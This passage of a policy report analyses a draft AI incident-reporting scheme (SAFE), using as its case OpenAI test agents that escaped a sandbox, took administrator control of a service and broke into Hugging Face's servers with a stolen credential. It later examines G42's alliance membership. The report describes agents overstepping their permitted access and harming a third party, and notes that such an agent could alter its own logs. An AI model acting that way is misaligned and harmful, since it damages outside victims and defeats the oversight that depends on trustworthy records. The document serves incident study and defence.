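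"Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," the drafters wrote. Members would also have to report an incident that happened because someone mistook a real system for a simulated one. This fits Anthropic's three cases, in which a configuration error left the tests connected to the internet. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face either, so a rule limited to deliberate attacks would miss the incident that led to the alliance. Such a rule would also leave members arguing over what a model meant to do.

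Members would also report some near misses. Krell expects these to be the most useful reports, because breaches make the news anyway, while nobody hears about an agent that tests a boundary and fails. Most of the 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's record failed. If all of them had failed, the company might have had nothing to disclose, but others could still have learned which routes the agents tried.

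Deciding which near misses to report will be hard. Agents run into limits during ordinary work, as when a sandbox stops one from downloading a library from an unapproved site. SAFE would get more reports than it could handle if members sent in every blocked request, but if they send only those they consider serious, each company decides what the others learn about it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition covers events that caused harm and events that could have, but the paper doesn't claim that this definition is ready to apply. SAFE's main categories avoid part of the problem, because it is easier to establish that an agent logged in without permission than that it might have done harm.

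Lawmakers have had similar trouble defining incidents. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents the law covers.

The scope may also be too narrow. In *SAFE Explained*, Brandon James Allen of the cloud security company Mitiga argues that it should cover more than harm to third parties, since most AI activity takes place inside a company's own systems. He adds that sometimes the incident is something the AI failed to do. For example, a triage model might dismiss a real alert, and other companies using the same model would want to know about it.

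### What evidence would they keep?

After an incident, members would preserve the prompts, the agent's step-by-step trace, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. According to TinyFish's newsletter article *What the evidence list actually defines*, the draft has nine categories of evidence in all, including the points at which a person approved something.

In the Hugging Face case, the prompts would show what OpenAI had asked the agents to do, and the traces would show when they began to consider Hugging Face a target. The tool calls would show which commands they ran. The identities and permissions would show how one stolen credential gave access to several clusters.

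Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that he thinks of the harness as the "flight recorder" because it can see everything the agent does. The comparison holds only if the agent can't tamper with the log. An agent that gains administrator rights on the machine where the harness runs could delete or alter the log, so a careful operator would send a copy to a separate system as the agent works.

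Investigators may also need records from both sides. Hugging Face had the traces of the attack on its servers, while OpenAI had the agents' instructions and messages. A reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* describes a similar problem at Alibaba. A cloud firewall detected unusual activity, which the team first assumed was an ordinary security incident. The team identified its own agent, ROME, as the source only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records.

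Ariel Parnes, Mitiga's co-founder, suggests that security leaders ask how much of SAFE's evidence they could produce if one of their agents had gone rogue yesterday. Whatever is missing becomes their work plan for the next year or two. Mitiga sells software that collects such records, but a company can use the test without buying anything or joining SAFE.

The evidence would be dangerous to store because it may include working attack code and live passwords. Axios describes a duty to preserve it, which doesn't necessarily mean sending all of it to the exchange. If SAFE did collect everything in one place, the exchange would become an attractive target.

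### Who would analyse the reports, and what would they publish?

SAFE would compare members' reports and look for controls that keep failing. The Linux Foundation says each review should cover models, safeguards, tools, the agent's environment, monitoring, human operations and the supply chain. Several of these failed together at Hugging Face, and examining the model alone would not have revealed the excessive permissions or the alerts that nobody connected.

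The exchange could then publish five kinds of material. The examples below are invented, but each responds to something that went wrong in July.

| What SAFE might publish | Example based on the Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Reusable tests | A test of whether an agent can get from a test environment to the internet |
| Machine-readable policies | A rule that no shared account may control more than one cluster |
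| Detection rules | An alert for uploaded datasets that try to read a server's secrets |
| Reference configurations | A standard set-up for cyber tests, with monitoring switched on |
| Incident response guidance | Advice to have a model ready that will analyse attack code |

Some members already have tools that could use this material, such as Microsoft's RAMPART.

The drafters recommend independent governance, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings, but they don't appear to have named anyone to provide it. According to TinyFish, reports would go to the alliance, not to an independent third party. Many of the alliance's members are security vendors, and a vendor that read a competitor's report could use it to win that competitor's customers. The move to the Linux Foundation didn't settle who could read the reports.

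Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who wrote the CircleID article, wants public institutions to have a role from the start. SAFE would help decide what counts as an AI incident and what evidence matters, and he considers that a form of governance. He compares it with the internet's system of names and addresses, which the US government began handing to a private body in 1998. Questions about the system's international legitimacy took nearly twenty years to settle. He suggests that bodies such as the OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, help write the categories and distribute the lessons, but he doesn't want governments to have a veto or see confidential reports.

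### Would OpenAI have met the deadlines?

Members would have to tell affected organisations as soon as possible. They would have 72 hours to notify customers of a "credible" data exposure, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and four business days to report the incident to SAFE. A preliminary public account would follow within 30 days, and an update on repairs within 90.

The press accounts of the draft give these limits but not the event from which they are counted. For OpenAI, plausible start dates are Thursday 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and Monday 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

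| Step | Limit | Due if the clock starts on 16 July | Due if it starts on 20 July | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible | – | – | Contacted Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure | 72 hours | 19 July | 23 July | Found no effect on its own customers' data |
| Report to SAFE in confidence | 4 business days | 22 July | 24 July | SAFE didn't exist yet |
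| Publish a preliminary account | 30 days | 15 August | 19 August | Announced its role on 21 July and added details on 28 July |
| Publish an update on repairs | 90 days | 14 October | 18 October | Published a technical report on 26 August and training guidelines on 28 September |

OpenAI would have met the 30-day limit, measured from either date, if its July posts counted as a preliminary account. Its technical report came 37 days after it learned of its role, so it would have been a week late if SAFE required that much detail. OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, include a section on investigating misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. But they describe general practices for future training, while a SAFE update would report on the repairs after one incident.

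The 72-hour rule matters more for Hugging Face's customers. The company disclosed the incident on 16 July while it was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data, and OpenAI later reported that the agents had downloaded a private file from one user's account. A separate 72-hour period would presumably start for that user once someone had credible evidence of the download.

If every deadline ran from the start of the incident, OpenAI couldn't have complied. The break-in began on Saturday 11 July, so the confidential report would have been due on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew what to report. Counting from when a company discovers an incident is fairer, but it favours companies that don't look for incidents. The reader who described the Alibaba case also claims that Anthropic didn't examine its logs until OpenAI's disclosure. If so, Anthropic would have had no deadline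 until then under a discovery rule.

OpenAI's main failure was that it didn't notice the break-in at Hugging Face for a week, and a reporting deadline wouldn't have fixed that. Reporting an earlier near miss might have been more useful. On Sunday 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that event had been reportable, OpenAI's report would have been due on Thursday 9 July, two days before the break-in.

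Preparing a confidential report might have brought together the leaders who handled the 5 July incident and the team that had seen agents exchanging messages in May. The report wouldn't have warned Hugging Face, because nobody knew it was a target. It is unclear whether SAFE would require such a report, since the agents had not yet reached anyone else's system. This is a good reason to widen the scope as Allen suggests.

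### How does SAFE compare with NASA's system?

The alliance modelled SAFE on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers since the 1970s. The NASA system has received roughly two million reports, according to Mitiga.

Accascina once filed a report himself after briefly flying through the corner of a restricted area over California. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing happened, but another pilot could mishear the same words with worse results. Accascina reported the mistake because the report went to NASA, which couldn't punish him, and because filing promptly gave him limited immunity from punishment by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

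| | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mainly individual pilots and controllers | Mainly companies |
| Who holds the reports | NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots or employ them | The alliance, with independent governance still to be arranged |
| Anonymity | NASA removes identifying details and returns the slip bearing the reporter's name | A principle in the draft, without a working procedure |
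| Protection from penalties | The FAA waives penalties for inadvertent violations reported within ten days | None |
| Exceptions to the protection | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders | Not applicable |
| What the public sees | A database and bulletins open to everyone | Members' preliminary accounts and SAFE's recommendations, both with exceptions |

TinyFish reports that nobody has ever exposed the identity of someone who used NASA's system. SAFE would struggle to match this record even with the same procedure. An anonymous report of a misheard radio call could have come from any of many thousands of pilots. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so readers could easily guess which of them had lost control of an agent during a cyber test in July 2026.

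Boitano told Axios that investigators in NASA's system can use data from flight recorders, and the Linux Foundation described the system as a response to flight accidents. Both descriptions confuse NASA's system with accident investigation. NASA's system mostly gathers people's own accounts of minor events, and reporting an accident to it earns no immunity. Accident investigators work separately and rely on flight recorders. SAFE would ask companies for both candid reports of small failures and the detailed evidence that an accident inquiry needs. Requiring that evidence could discourage candid reports, just as pilots might hesitate to write to NASA if they had to include the cockpit recording.

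### Would companies report without legal protection?

SAFE has no formal safe harbor, a legal rule that would protect companies from penalties if they reported as required. The alliance couldn't create one by itself. The FAA can promise leniency because it would otherwise impose the penalty, but a group of companies can't bind regulators, prosecutors or someone else's customers. The drafters acknowledge this, writing that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", according to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*.

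The same article warns that in a lawsuit, a lawyer could demand the evidence a member keeps for SAFE. The worry is realistic, since Alabama's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI. After a serious breach, though, a company can expect to be sued and usually has to keep its records anyway, so SAFE would add little risk. Near misses might otherwise leave no detailed file, so companies have the strongest legal reason to avoid writing those reports, even though Krell considers them the most useful.

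Nvidia expects companies to take part anyway, because security firms already share information about threats. "There's been very little pushback," Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy head of information security, told Axios. "They want to share."

Security firms do share a lot of information, but much of it is data about attackers, such as the addresses they use and the files they leave behind. A company loses little by publishing an intruder's address, but a SAFE report would describe the company's own agent and its own staff's decisions. Soriano was also speaking just after the draft came out, before any member had to submit an embarrassing report.

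The summer's events give Nvidia some support. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all published accounts of serious failures without a safe harbor. But Hugging Face was the victim, and OpenAI came forward only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. SAFE depends on companies voluntarily reporting incidents that nobody else has noticed, which they have less reason to do.

Studies of incident reporting support the aim of SAFE more than its present design. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, points out that testing before release can miss many risks, because they depend on how people use a model and may appear only afterwards. It draws on the reporting systems that healthcare and transport have long used. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent outside body to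 receive reports and compulsory reporting of some incidents, neither of which SAFE has so far.

The Federation of American Scientists also modeled its proposed AI incident hub on NASA's system, and reporting would be voluntary, as with SAFE. But the federation wanted the federal government to run the hub, partly because many agencies know how to handle sensitive data. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the summer's incidents have already shown that voluntary reporting isn't enough. Arnold wants mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

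A government could offer companies immunity to encourage more reports, but the reader who commented on Accascina's article doubted that voters would accept this after so many failures at AI companies. Lawmakers could choose a narrower protection, such as keeping the SAFE report itself out of court while letting lawyers obtain the underlying records. A company could then discuss frankly what went wrong and still face the consequences.

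### Can reports be confidential if there is a public deadline?

Parnes distinguishes learning from disclosure. He argues that companies share the minimum when a rule forces them to disclose. His example of such a rule is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requirement that listed companies announce a serious cyber incident within four business days. In his view, SAFE will work only if "engineers, not lawyers" shape the discussion.

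SAFE has the same four-day limit for its confidential report, followed by a public account within 30 days. Engineers might write the confidential report freely if the company didn't have to publish an account soon afterward. Because it does, its lawyers will probably check both texts for contradictions.

Members would have room to delay their public reports. According to Axios, a public report is due only "when appropriate", and Cybersecurity Dive quotes an exception for "security, legal and investigative constraints". Some exception is necessary, because an early report could reveal an unrepaired flaw. But almost any incident involves a legal constraint, so a reluctant member could postpone its report for a long time.

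Accascina proposes a clearer rule, under which reports stay confidential but the lessons become public by default. Any exception would need a written reason, a time limit and a review. The company could correct mistakes and point out real dangers, but it wouldn't decide alone whether to publish.

A quick public account may also be wrong. Hugging Face's first guesses about the attacker's model were found to be wrong within five days, so a 30-day limit would have left time to correct them. OpenAI's investigation took longer, so SAFE would also need a way to update preliminary reports.

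### How would SAFE fit with the law?

Members would still have to obey every existing reporting law, and a report to SAFE wouldn't count as notice to the SEC or any other authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, separates voluntary information sharing from formal incident reporting. SAFE is voluntary, although its deadlines resemble legal ones.

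The deadlines may not match, either. The SEC's four business days begin when a company decides that an incident is material, meaning important to investors. European data protection law generally gives companies 72 hours to notify the regulator after they become aware of a breach of personal data, while SAFE's 72-hour limit is for notifying customers. After one intrusion, a company might have to write several reports with different definitions and starting points, just when its security team is busiest.

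SAFE could reduce this work by using the legal regimes' definitions and forms where possible. Where SAFE's rules conflict with the law, the law would take priority, so SAFE couldn't promise to keep a fact confidential if a member had to disclose it to a regulator.

### Can it work without OpenAI and Anthropic?

The two laboratories whose incidents did most to prompt SAFE don't belong to the alliance. Cybersecurity Dive considered it unclear how much support the guidelines would get, given the two laboratories' influence. The drafters intend the rules to apply equally to open and closed models and have invited all AI developers to comment. However, neither laboratory would have to report anything unless it joined.

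Without the laboratories, SAFE could still collect victims' accounts of incidents. Hugging Face, which helped write the draft, could have reported what the agents did on its servers, but it couldn't have supplied OpenAI's prompts or explained how the agents escaped from their test. Companies that run the laboratories' models could report failures in ordinary use, which may be more common than escapes from tests.

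Outsiders can find some incidents without the developer's help. In the week the draft appeared, Muncaster reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found models from both companies carrying out "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations.

Another open-source project, FLARE-AI, would let anyone report a problem with a general-purpose AI system. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced it on 1 July. FLARE-AI sends one report to everyone who needs to see it, which could help when a victim doesn't know whose agent attacked it, as happened to Hugging Face. At launch, though, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. OpenAI also knew of Hugging Face's disclosure by 17 July but didn't connect it with its own agents for three days, so it might have overlooked a direct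 report too.

### Where does the draft stand?

The alliance is taking comments on GitHub, where anyone can raise a problem or propose a change to the text. Security specialists have mostly welcomed the idea publicly. Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security told Muncaster that as more organisations contribute evidence, they can better spot new attack patterns and avoid duplicating one another's work. Accascina and the Mitiga staff also support the scheme, with the changes they propose.

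In early September, after the move to the Linux Foundation, THE Journal described SAFE as one of the alliance's active projects. The alliance's website still listed it as a current request for comments. As of early December, the alliance doesn't appear to have announced a revised text, a start date for the pilot phase or an organisation to hold the reports.

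## Why did G42 join, and what does it mean for the UAE?

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, announced on 27 July 2026, the day the alliance launched, that it was joining. G42 sells computing power and AI services, so it earns money when governments and companies run AI in its data centres. It also needs American chips, and on 10 July the US government had begun letting it import them without a licence, an exemption that lasts until April 2027. There is still no public sign that G42 has given the alliance any code, staff or money. Its membership looks more like a commercial and diplomatic move than a security programme.

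### What is G42?

G42 was founded in 2018. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president, and he also chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council. G42's investors include the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft, according to 界面's *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元* (2026).

G42 is a company, but the UAE government often works through it. In June 2026, the UAE sent a delegation to Washington for the Pax Silica summit, a US-led meeting on AI supply chains. The delegation included G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*.

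Most of G42's business is in cloud computing, data centres and AI applications. It also had several years' experience with open-weight models before it joined the alliance. Its AI company Inception released Jais, a model for Arabic and English, in 2023, together with the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI and the American chip maker Cerebras. In 2025 MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that they built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The university has since made a version on a base model of its own. (The better-known Falcon models come from the Technology Innovation Institute, or TII, a government research body in Abu Dhabi.)

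### What did Peng Xiao say?

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, explained the decision in a post on X quoted by The National. He wrote that AI's future depends partly on "how securely and confidently nations and enterprises can build on" it. He called open frontier models an essential part of that future, "alongside frontier closed models", and said that developers should build in security, trust and sovereign control from the start.

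The post closely follows the launch announcement, in which NVIDIA also wrote that defenders need both kinds of model and mentioned "sovereign control". Peng didn't name a tool G42 would publish or a problem it would work on.

By including closed models, Peng could support open models without criticising OpenAI, one of G42's most important partners. G42 is building a data centre for OpenAI, and Nvidia had just used OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face to launch the alliance.

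### How did Washington come to trust G42?

Until 2024, some American officials and members of Congress considered G42 a security risk. They feared that advanced American technology would reach China through the group, which had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 and related companies. G42 denied wrongdoing.

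By then G42 had begun to side with the US over China. Peng said in late 2023 that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both countries. Its investment fund sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on security practices, with assurances to the US and UAE governments.

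In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments agreed to cooperate on AI, and G42 announced Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. That was still the forecast in late October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

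The United States approved advanced chip exports to G42 in November 2025. G42 (2025) said the chips would come under its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance rules it had developed under US Commerce Department guidelines. These involve extensive physical and cyber security measures and regular audits, according to the UAE's ambassador in Washington (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

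In February 2026 G42 went further, proposing a system that would continuously verify where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, instead of relying on periodic audits. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the design uses cryptographic tracking. If G42 secretly passed a chip to a Chinese company, the system should show it as missing or misused. American officials would presumably learn a good deal about who uses Abu Dhabi's computers, though not necessarily what they use them for.

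G42's public standing in Washington had improved considerably by then. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, appeared with Peng at Davos in January and called the UAE and G42 a critical partner, according to G42 (2026). He also stressed that trusted partners should run AI on American technology. The State Department was more reserved in April. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the department promised the UAE continued access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance" and acknowledged G42's progress in building its controls.

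### An approval that expires in April 2027

The Commerce Department loosened the rules again on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets several groups of buyers bring advanced AI chips into the UAE without a licence, though the terms differ by group.

| Buyer | Licence-free AI chips | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Doesn't cover state-owned companies or government contractors |
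| G42 and Core42 | Yes | Expires on 6 April 2027 |
| OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle, Meta, Apple and xAI | Yes | No expiry date; also covers other controlled goods, such as thermal cameras for data centres |
| Other companies in the UAE | No | Must apply for approval or a licence |

To keep its approval, G42 has to become a US company by the April deadline or apply again. The Commerce Department normally has 30 days to decide on such an application. Even approved buyers face separate restrictions on what they do with the chips and who uses them. In *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig cautioned against headlines suggesting broad new access for companies in the UAE.

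Five days after the rule took effect, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to البيان's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September G42 was in early talks to raise billions of dollars. A large American shareholding might help it qualify as a US company, but neither report establishes that this was the purpose.

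Moving its headquarters to the United States would make G42's chip supply more secure but could weaken Emirati control. Washington can already decide which chips G42 receives, and the move would also bring more of the company's decisions under American law.

### What does sovereign control mean for a state that buys its chips abroad?

Sovereign control means that a state or company can run and govern an AI system on infrastructure it controls. Technology companies use "sovereign" more loosely. At the launch of Stargate UAE, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, called the project a "sovereign AI platform", although two American companies will operate it. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the platform would connect Emirati agencies' data to the world's most advanced models, which presumably include OpenAI's closed ones.

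A data centre in Abu Dhabi lets the UAE keep data in the country, gives local courts and regulators a building they can inspect, and keeps the service running if an undersea cable breaks. But a foreign company that holds the model's weights can still refuse a request or withdraw the model.

If hackers break into an Emirati ministry and its security team uses a closed AI model to read the logs, the provider's guardrails may block the work, as they did at Hugging Face. The US government might also intervene, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, so the ministry could lose access to an American model over an unrelated dispute.

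If the team has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on the ministry's own machines, neither the developer nor Washington can switch it off, and the logs stay in the building. The team doesn't need a gigawatt of computing power, since a few desktop computers can hold GLM-5.2. If the United States stopped selling new machines, the existing ones would keep working until they broke down.

The ministry could also buy chips under the government's own approval, which doesn't expire in April. But that approval wouldn't cover a state-owned oil company or G42 as a contractor. If G42 lost its approval, a ministry that had outsourced its AI to G42 would be in a weaker position than one with its own machines and staff.

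| What the UAE depends on | Who can restrict it | What a locally run open model changes |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | The US government | Nothing, though one security team needs few of them |
| The current model | A closed model's developer, sometimes under US orders | Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy |
| The next model | Its developer and the developer's government | Nothing, unless the UAE can train its own |
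| Confidentiality of data | Whoever operates the model and the machines | The organisation keeps the data if it operates both |
| Skilled staff | Employers competing for the same people | The organisation needs more of them |

The UAE's hardest problem with open models is where to get the next one. The strongest this summer were all Chinese, and G42 had removed Chinese hardware to satisfy Washington, which is also wary of Chinese models. The July chip rule doesn't ban Emirati companies from running the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but G42 would take a political risk by building its security services on that model while seeking to renew its approval.

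Emirati models would avoid that risk. Abu Dhabi has two institutions that can train them, MBZUAI and TII, and plenty of money and electricity. But training a model as strong as the leading closed ones takes far more chips than running GLM-5.2, so the UAE would again be subject to American export rules. Building on an American open model such as Nvidia's Nemotron would be a reasonable compromise, because the UAE could keep using the versions already released even if Nvidia stopped releasing new ones.

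Running an open model without an outside provider also has a drawback, because only the state can then check for abuse by its officials. A provider that monitors its customers can detect an official who uses the model to attack someone.

### The UAE's record on AI security

G42 had made public commitments on AI security well before the alliance existed. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and published its own safety framework on 6 February 2025. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology, cyber security and autonomous decision-making. If a model approached a threshold, G42 would add safeguards, change the model's behaviour or limit its release (G42, 2025).

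METR, which later examined OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, helped develop the framework along with the safety organisation SaferAI. G42 also promised an annual external review and a public transparency report. The board that oversees all this consists of four G42 executives, including its general counsel, so the external review matters a great deal. One weakness of the framework is that G42 releases open models and can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

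G42 also launched a public leaderboard that compares models' risks in cyber security, chemistry and biology. It promised to share threat intelligence with other companies, much as the alliance now proposes in SAFE.

At GISEC Global 2026, a cyber security exhibition in Dubai, Core42 agreed to work with TII on security and digital sovereignty technology developed in the UAE. Telecompaper's *Core42 and TII partner on sovereign cloud and AI security* says that Core42 contributes its sovereign cloud and AI services, and TII its security research. This agreement is closer to reducing the UAE's dependence on foreign suppliers than anything G42 has announced with the alliance, although it is still some way from a working product.

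G42 appears to be the only Emirati organisation among the 122 members on Nvidia's list. TII and MBZUAI, which do much of Abu Dhabi's work on open models, are not on it.

### Has G42 contributed anything?

There is no public record of G42 contributing software, research, staff or funding to the alliance. Nvidia didn't include it among the companies it credited with software or research at the launch, or in the longer list it published on 4 August. Virtualization & Cloud Review didn't mention G42 either when it described members' documented contributions in September, when the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation.

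G42 probably did not help with SAFE, since it publicises most of its American partnerships and has not mentioned this work. It might still have contributed without public credit, because the Linux Foundation said the proposal was drafted by five named organisations and unidentified "other members".

G42 isn't unusual in this, because most members haven't announced a contribution and the Open Secure AI Alliance doesn't ask for a minimum one. G42 could, for example, publish its safety tests or release a model for investigating intrusions in Arabic, which would help defenders across the region.

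G42 could also be useful to SAFE because it operates data centres. The draft's reviewers would ask whether a cloud or hosting company had undermined controls that everyone else assumed were in place. If an agent escaped from a test in Abu Dhabi, investigators might need records from the company that built or ran the site as well as from the model's developer.

### Security, business or diplomacy?

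G42 probably didn't join mainly to improve the UAE's defences. Anyone can download the alliance's open tools without joining, and G42 hasn't said that it uses any of them. If defence were its main reason, it would probably have announced at least one project by now. The safety framework and the TII agreement do suggest that G42 takes AI security seriously, and the UAE has an interest in defences that no foreign supplier can turn off.

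The commercial explanation fits better. Core42 sells cloud services to customers who want sovereign control, and customers who run open models need computing power. G42 earns money from that computing power whether the model is open or closed. In October Peng said that the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). A company with that ambition has to persuade foreign governments that their data and AI services are safe in Abu Dhabi, and belonging to a security alliance with Microsoft and IBM may help a little.

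G42's largest recent deals, though, involve closed models. On 2 November the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC signed an agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy frontier AI (Gnana, 2026, *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*). It was one of several agreements OpenAI made in Abu Dhabi that week, covering energy, investment and government services. Regional funds were also discussing a share in a fundraising round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). G42's main risk in supporting the alliance may have been damage to its relationship with OpenAI, but that evidently didn't happen.

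The diplomatic explanation also has some support. *Abu Dhabi’s G42 Joins Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI Alliance*, published by UAE Preferred, a site that promotes Emirati-American business, presents the membership as the next step in the technology partnership between the UAE and the US. It also claims that G42 is helping to set "the security standards that will govern open-source AI development". That is an exaggeration, because the alliance has no power to govern open models and G42 isn't a named author of the alliance's only draft standard.

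Joining publicly aligned G42 with a mostly American coalition when its chip approval was due to expire in less than nine months. Membership couldn't have won G42 that approval, which came before it joined, and has no formal role in a renewal. OpenAI and Google have better terms under the same rule and never joined. G42's record of keeping American chips secure should matter far more to the Commerce Department than its membership.
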